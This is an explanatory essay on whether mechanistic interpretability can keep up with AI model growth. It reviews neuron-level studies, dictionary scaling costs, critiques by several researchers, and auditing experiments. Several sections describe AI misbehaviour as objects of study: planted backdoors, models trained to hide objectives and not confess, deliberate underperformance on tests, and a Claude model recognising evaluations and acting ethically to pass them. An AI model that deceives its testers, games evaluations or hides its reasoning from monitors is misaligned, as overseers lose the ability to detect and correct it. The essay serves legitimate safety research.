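Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports research projects under Anthropic's guidance, appeared on November 23. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks at a neuron's output as well as its input. A neuron always adds the same vector w to the residual stream, and only the vector's sign and size vary. The researchers interpreted this vector with the J-lens, which shows the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say.

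One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It promotes the token "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron has one simple function, but the inputs that activate it mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't mention John.

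Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once and found that they did in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Otherwise, a researcher labelling neurons would need a separate way to read each layer.

Facts were harder to locate, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers could interpret the individual neurons even though none represented the whole fact. In superposition, by contrast, the neurons that share a feature may have no obvious connection to it.

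The 1% figure is lower than a figure based on how many subjects activate a neuron would be, because it doesn't count a neuron that writes "John" in two unrelated situations. It is also limited by the J-lens, which can only show concepts that fit in one token. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the averages behind the lens, and described an improved version that discards most of those positions.

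### Using neurons for safety work

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons help with practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose suitable neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their J-lens readings. Neither method required training a dictionary or labeling examples.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly done worse than trained probes. Neurons take almost no effort to try, so they could be useful for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet. The study gives no general reason to prefer them when labelled examples exist.

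Steering went better. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in models that had received extra training. The researchers compared each neuron before and after that training in models with three kinds of planted problem:

- backdoors, in which a trigger in the prompt sets off unwanted behavior
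- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

The extra training appeared to reuse functions that neurons already had, so an auditor can start from existing labels and look for the neurons that changed. As with the planted flaw that Amodei described, success here may not carry over to problems that nobody planted.

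The last experiment concerns unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them, in a way that resembles a backdoor, and the neurons helped show how. Looking inside the models was useful here because testing only their answers could have made the same methods look successful.

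### Three percentages with different meanings

The figures of 1.7%, 70% and 90% come from different tests, as the table shows.

| Figure | Model | What was counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short description predicts about half or more of the variation in activation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning, as judged by Cammarata with AI tools |
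| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with related offshoots |

The choice of criterion affects the result far more than sampling error does. For a random sample of 500 neurons, chance alone would usually move a result of 70% by no more than about four percentage points. Such a sample should contain only eight or nine readable neurons by the 2023 criterion, compared with about 350 by the new one.

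The difference in criteria can explain much of that gap. A neuron with one main meaning and many weaker, related ones would pass Cammarata's test but could fail the older one, because a description of only the main meaning would get the others wrong. Human judges had also found far more than 1.7% of neurons readable before 2026. In blinded tests in 2022, a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models. But in a study of a one-layer model the next year, the median rating was 0 out of 14, so the results depend heavily on the model and the test.

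The 70% and 90% figures are for different models and different units. GPT-2 XL's neurons use an older activation function that never outputs a strongly negative number, so each effectively has one pole. Cammarata argues, plausibly, that larger and newer models have more specialized neurons. Measuring that would require applying the same criterion to both models, with the same agents and the same treatment of weak activations. Scoring the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL by the 2023 method would show how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions.

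### How other researchers reacted

The most enthusiastic responses came from outside interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, wondered whether the day it was published was one of the most important in deep learning. Ball was more careful in his own essay, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which warns that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding, or only about what it means. Evžen Wybitul, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the work merely "fine".

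Neel Nanda, who had called the standard for a single meaning too loose, also thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. Cammarata accepts that a neuron can have two or three meanings, but prefers to see it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings because the network treats those meanings as similar. The dispute is partly about words, since Nanda can accept every observation about such a neuron and still call it polysemantic.

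His other objection, that neurons can act differently in combination, would remain even if researchers agreed on terminology. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million possible pairs, and correct labels for all the neurons would not show which pairs do something that neither neuron does alone. Researchers have to trace circuits to find that out.

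Cammarata expects this to get easier as researchers explain more neurons, as in a crossword, where each answer limits the ones that cross it. He doubts that anyone will find deception by looking for a single "deception" neuron and thinks researchers will first need to understand the smaller parts that contribute to it. He also raises the idea that studying neurons this way might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls "highly speculative."

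Goodfire does not expect neurons to be enough. Neurons exist only in MLP layers, not in attention heads or the residual stream. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable. He predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, another tool that finds features with several dimensions.

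The choice of text is another open question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply posted on November 14, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, where people most need a warning. The writer asks what text Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens known to confuse models, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. The request is reasonable, because a neuron in BERT once seemed to be about song titles until researchers tried a different dataset.

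### A smaller share but a larger number

The most direct check of Goodfire's measurements so far concerns the 92.2% result, which came from a single model. In November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The study measured how many neurons had to be kept in each model if its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

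The share of neurons needed on each token fell as models grew in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This supports the idea that larger models are sparser, but even 21.5% is much more than the 7.8% of expert neurons that Goodfire kept. The number of neurons needed still rose in every family, because the models grew faster than the share fell.

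| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These totals are for predicting text in general. Studying one behavior may require far fewer neurons, as the circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest. The study also counts neurons without interpreting them, so despite its title it does not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job.

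The 7.8% figure excludes the shared expert in the model Goodfire tested. This expert runs on every token whatever the router chooses, and Goodfire left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, they found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

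The study also gives reason to doubt how selective expert neurons are. The router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons, which could make the neurons seem to respond strongly to only a few kinds of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. Goodfire's model may be different, because its router depends less on which token it receives, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there. It plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next by labelling neurons itself.

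## Whether interpretability can keep up with model growth

In the model families that inneratom-ai measured, larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. Whether interpretability gets easier or harder as models grow depends on which of those figures matters more. Similarly, much of the disagreement about whether researchers can keep up comes from people meaning different things by "keeping up."

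### Share, speed and detection

Keeping up with model growth can mean that researchers explain about the same share of each new model. Suppose they can explain 90% of the neurons in a model with 300,000 neurons and, a few years later, 90% of the neurons in a model with 3 million. They have kept up by that standard, but the number of unexplained neurons has risen from 30,000 to 300,000.

Keeping up can also mean explaining a model before its developer releases it. Lieberum's team studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, says that studying this one behavior took months of intensive work. Even a method that eventually explained everything would come too late if it took longer than the time between one model and the next.

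People who worry about safety often want only to detect particular dangers reliably, which may require explaining very little of the model. Google DeepMind's linear probe almost always ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, and nobody had to understand how the model recognized them. But the probe needed labelled examples, which don't exist for a danger that nobody has seen. Even explaining 99% of a model might not reveal such a danger if it lay in the other 1%.

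### What a dictionary costs as models grow

Researchers have to train new sparse autoencoders or transcoders for each new model, so the cost matters for both share and speed. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. If the residual stream has d entries, a standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, 4d² in its attention heads and 8d² in its MLP layer. A dictionary of n directions for the residual stream needs an encoder weight and a decoder weight for each direction and entry, or 2nd in total. With k directions per entry, n = kd, and the ratio is

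dictionary weights / layer weights = 2kd² / 12d² = k/6.

With k = 100 directions per entry, the dictionary has about 17 times as many weights as the layer it describes. A dictionary that large takes a lot of compute, but the ratio doesn't depend on the model's width, d. As long as k stays the same, the dictionary only has to grow in proportion to the model.

The number of activations needed for training probably also grows in proportion to n. The table shows the effect of doubling a model's width while keeping the number of layers fixed, assuming developers also increase the training text in proportion to the model's parameters.

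| Quantity | k stays the same | k doubles too |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 4 times | 4 times |
| Computing needed to train the model | 16 times | 16 times |
| Features per layer | 2 times | 4 times |
| Dictionary weights | 4 times | 8 times |
| Computing needed to train the dictionary | 8 times | 32 times |

As models grow, dictionaries will need less compute relative to the models they describe if k, the number of features per entry in a layer, stays the same, and more if k doubles whenever the width does. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Larger models probably know more rare facts, which would raise k, but a layer has room for more features per entry only if those features are rarer.

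Researchers worked on superposition for some time without settling this problem. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023) conceded that the team's longer-term path to scaling had "often been obscure" because the team had concentrated on the foundations. Some later methods don't require training dictionaries. The J-lens needs one table per layer, and researchers who study neurons directly have nothing extra to train. Their main work is labelling neurons and tracing how they act together. Labelling grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but tracing could grow much faster, since doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

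### Are larger models easier to read?

If neurons in larger models were easier to interpret, the work per neuron would fall as the number of neurons rose. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models have more interpretable neurons, using nine image models. The oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. Some of the nine were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

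The researchers chose 84 neurons at random from each model and recruited more than 1,900 people online, with 30 people judging each neuron. For each neuron, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that activated it least. The participant then said which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. For all nine models, synthetic images made by gradient ascent helped people less than photographs did.

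The 80% also came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the dataset. When the researchers repeated it for two models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People could recognize what activated a neuron most strongly but had a limited understanding of the rest of its behavior.

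Zimmermann and colleagues themselves describe a plausible argument for the opposite result. If neurons are polysemantic because a network has too few of them and resorts to superposition, a larger network should need less superposition. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* similarly argues that networks without enough neurons have to compress what they represent. Cammarata's family of image models seems to offer some support, since the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

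The study included a fairly direct test of this argument because it covered both ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, a wider version of the same model. The extra width made no practical difference to the scores. The study also found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a neuron fires and how easy it is to interpret, although one might expect neurons that fire rarely to be easier.

But the two sides may be measuring different things. People can recognize a neuron that responds to all cars as easily as one that responds only to sports cars, so neurons could become more specific without becoming more readable in this test. The study's largest model also had only about 13 times as many parameters as its smallest, and most comparisons were between models that differed in design as well as size.

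A better experiment would compare models of many sizes that share one design and one dataset, with neurons chosen at random and judged by people who don't know which model they come from. It should include moderate activations as well as the strongest. Cammarata's image models, which vary widely in size, would suit this well. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate a cost of about $25,000 for more than 200,000 responses, enough to cover all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons. At that rate, a sample of 84 neurons from one model would cost about $300. The result would apply only to image models, so language models would need a separate experiment.

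### Amodei's race and the 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted a test that works like a medical scan and has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that researchers could build one within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

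Anthropic's goal is more urgent than his forecast. The company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A tool could meet that goal and still miss the most dangerous problem, and nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems to check it against.

Amodei proposed three ways to improve the odds: more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He thinks export limits could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. On his own dates, even two years would not be enough, because two years after 2027 is 2029, just before his forecast range begins.

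His answer to this kind of arithmetic is that partial progress still helps, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems. This is reasonable if partial tools find a useful share of the dangers, but less reassuring if the dangers that matter most are also the hardest to find.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that interpretability can keep up with model growth, however much time it has. They compare AI models to the weather, living things and human minds, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and people often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over another.

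Another argument is that advanced models are too large to capture in an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Their weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to leave out more than 99.9999999% of the data. If it still captured what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. Explanations will often leave out the unusual cases, which matter most for safety.

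This is a strong argument against a single short explanation of a whole model. But researchers don't need to hold everything in mind if they can look up the relevant parts. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* replies that biologists have made great progress on complex systems despite imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers can measure every activation and repeat any experiment. But that access doesn't make the models simple, and the company has a commercial interest in optimism.

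The essay's second argument is that interpretability has a poor track record. It lists methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them, from feature visualization to sparse autoencoders, and calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford University, disputes this kind of claim. It credits interpretability with better image classifiers as early as 2013 and, through the discovery of induction heads, with improved alternatives to the transformer. These examples show that the returns are above zero, but they mostly concern building better models, which would help developers more than safety researchers in Amodei's race.

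Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting at a higher level instead. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and change them to control a model's behavior. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he too has a stake in the comparison. It still works through a model's activations, so this part of the dispute is about which kind of interpretability to pursue.

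### Proving that a model is not deceptive

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda criticizes a common argument for interpretability that he once accepted: a deceptive model could tell its testers what they want to hear, but it might find it much harder to disguise its computations. He argues that this reasoning applies a double standard, because it treats the weaknesses of behavioral tests as fatal and overlooks equally serious ones in interpretability.

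He gives several reasons. Current tools miss features and have errors. A model may contain a "long tail" of odd special cases as well as its cleaner mechanisms. An advanced model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers' tools can't read them. Most importantly, although finding a deceptive mechanism would prove that it exists, a failed search would do little to show that the model has none.

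One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another replied that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts it was meant to explain. The proposal is sound in principle, but researchers would need a far stricter standard of understanding than they use now.

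An alternative to interpretability is to rely on models' self-reports, but companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, so a commercial model's self-reports may be less reliable than those of research models in experiments. If training puts less pressure on a model's internal activity, that activity could remain more reliable evidence for longer. This is a good reason to keep studying it, even if it never provides proof.

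Nanda agrees that interpretability is worth having as one layer of protection among several. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability test misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 10% of dangerous models get past both. If the interpretability test misses every model that the behavioral tests miss, 20% still get through. A weak test can therefore be valuable if it fails for different reasons than the other tests do.

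### Useful results or complete understanding

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind extended this reasoning into a research strategy, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how useful a given reduction was. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, and now thinks it should have done so sooner. Another reason was that models had begun to reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, and most existing techniques worked poorly on such behavior.

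Researchers who follow the strategy choose a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then a task on current models that measures progress toward it. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develop new ones only if those fail. They can also explore out of curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but then they need a task that confirms what they found.

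The main objection is that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before working them out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the surviving work will be whatever beat simpler methods, which may not be the work that produced understanding.

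The team's best defense against the critics is that a task can measure understanding itself, for example by having researchers look for a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. This defense works only if the task resembles the real problem. The team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching open admissions such as "I should lie now" but still miss actual deception.

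In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the older aim of full understanding. He compares such understanding to a programmer's debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future models to be very different from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

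Gao points to progress since the Mary-and-John study, whose circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. In OpenAI's models with few connections, researchers could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

He accepts that the sparse models cannot scale to the most advanced systems. He plans to build an interpretable version of OpenAI's GPT-1, then use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Measured by share or speed, this would leave interpretability many generations behind. It could only catch up if the same mechanisms recurred in later models, so that each one took less work than the last. One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and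 that a weaker version of the goal would hardly differ from the pragmatic one.

Other researchers want to put a limit on what an incomplete explanation can miss. Physicists use a set of techniques called renormalization to ignore a system's fine detail while keeping its large-scale behavior. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting these techniques to neural networks. If researchers could prove that the ignored details have little effect, they could rule out a danger without explaining everything in the network. The proposal is still a research agenda, and it leaves open which notion of scale suits a network.

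### Searching for planted behaviors

Practical tests can show whether current tools find problems, though they cannot settle whether complete understanding is possible. The planted-flaw exercise that Amodei described was a 2025 experiment by Sam Marks and colleagues. Their model exploited flaws in how its training scored answers, and they had also trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

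Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often such a search works. The same people also couldn't repeat the experiment, because they now knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, therefore built a larger test with 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent.

Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. The researchers planted every behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

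The table gives the success rates for ordinary chat, the three best tools and the worst one.

| Method available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the model's inputs and outputs. Each used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

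Tools that read or changed a model's activations helped the investigating agent somewhat on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made it slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. Steering toward honesty hurt the agent's performance most because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them.

Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One group of models expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But the agent did better with two of the simpler tools, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts.

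The agent often had useful evidence but failed to act on it. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People might have used the same clue better, so the results partly measure the agent's skill. A stronger agent could also change the ranking of the tools.

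These results give little sign that the 2027 goal is close. On the most difficult group of models, the tools averaged a 22.2% success rate, even with ten guesses. Real problems could be harder still, since behaviors planted through narrow training tend to leave traces that are relatively easy to read. In a separate experiment, however, investigators with access only to inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, so looking inside a model may sometimes be necessary.

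### A test that Claude had learned to recognize

Interpretability has also helped with a problem that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

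Jack Lindsey's team found a direction that represented a model's awareness of being tested. When they steered the model away from that direction, partly suppressing the awareness, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Anthropic's later J-lens experiment on the same model also uncovered misbehavior that ordinary testing had missed.

The best direction came from comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the new strategy, presents this as a leading example of a simple method that outperformed more complex ones.

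This was a success in terms of speed, because the result came in time for a decision about release, but the researchers still understood only a very small share of the model. The result also does not show that 8% is the true rate, because steering can have side effects. It is hard to tell whether a model misbehaves because it no longer suspects a test or because steering has disturbed something else.

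### What changes if AI agents do the research

AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and search for hidden behaviors in models. Goodfire expects these agents to let interpretability tools keep pace with the most advanced models. But agents can also help companies build those models faster, so speeding up interpretability research does not necessarily mean it will keep up.

Suppose interpretability needs R more years of work at its old speed, and dangerous models are D years away at theirs. If agents speed up interpretability by a factor of a and model development by a factor of b, interpretability is ready first when

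R/a < D/b, or a/b > R/D.

Amodei's 2025 forecasts put R, the time interpretability needs, at five to ten years and D, the time model development needs, at roughly one or two. For interpretability to keep up, agents would have to speed it up at least 2.5 times as much as model development, and perhaps ten times as much. If agents sped up both equally, both would finish sooner, but interpretability would still finish second. This calculation is crude because his forecasts may already assume some help from AI.

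AI agents may help interpretability more than they help model development. Labelling neurons is easy to divide among thousands of agents, while training a new model requires scarce chips and time. The field is also small enough that even a modest number of capable agents would multiply its labor. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that interpretability had fewer than 150 full-time researchers.

But labor may not be the main constraint. Researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation, and running more experiments would not settle that. The agents in *AuditBench* also often failed to use the tools they were given. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, they never tried it.

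Nanda thinks that highly reliable safeguards may depend on research by AI systems that are less advanced than the ones people fear but already well controlled. A further difficulty is that people would need some assurance about these systems before relying on their conclusions about other models. They could check some of the work without trusting whoever did it, for example by replacing neurons with their descriptions, as Tigges and colleagues did. That would expose a wrong description, but not a danger that the AI system had left out of its report.
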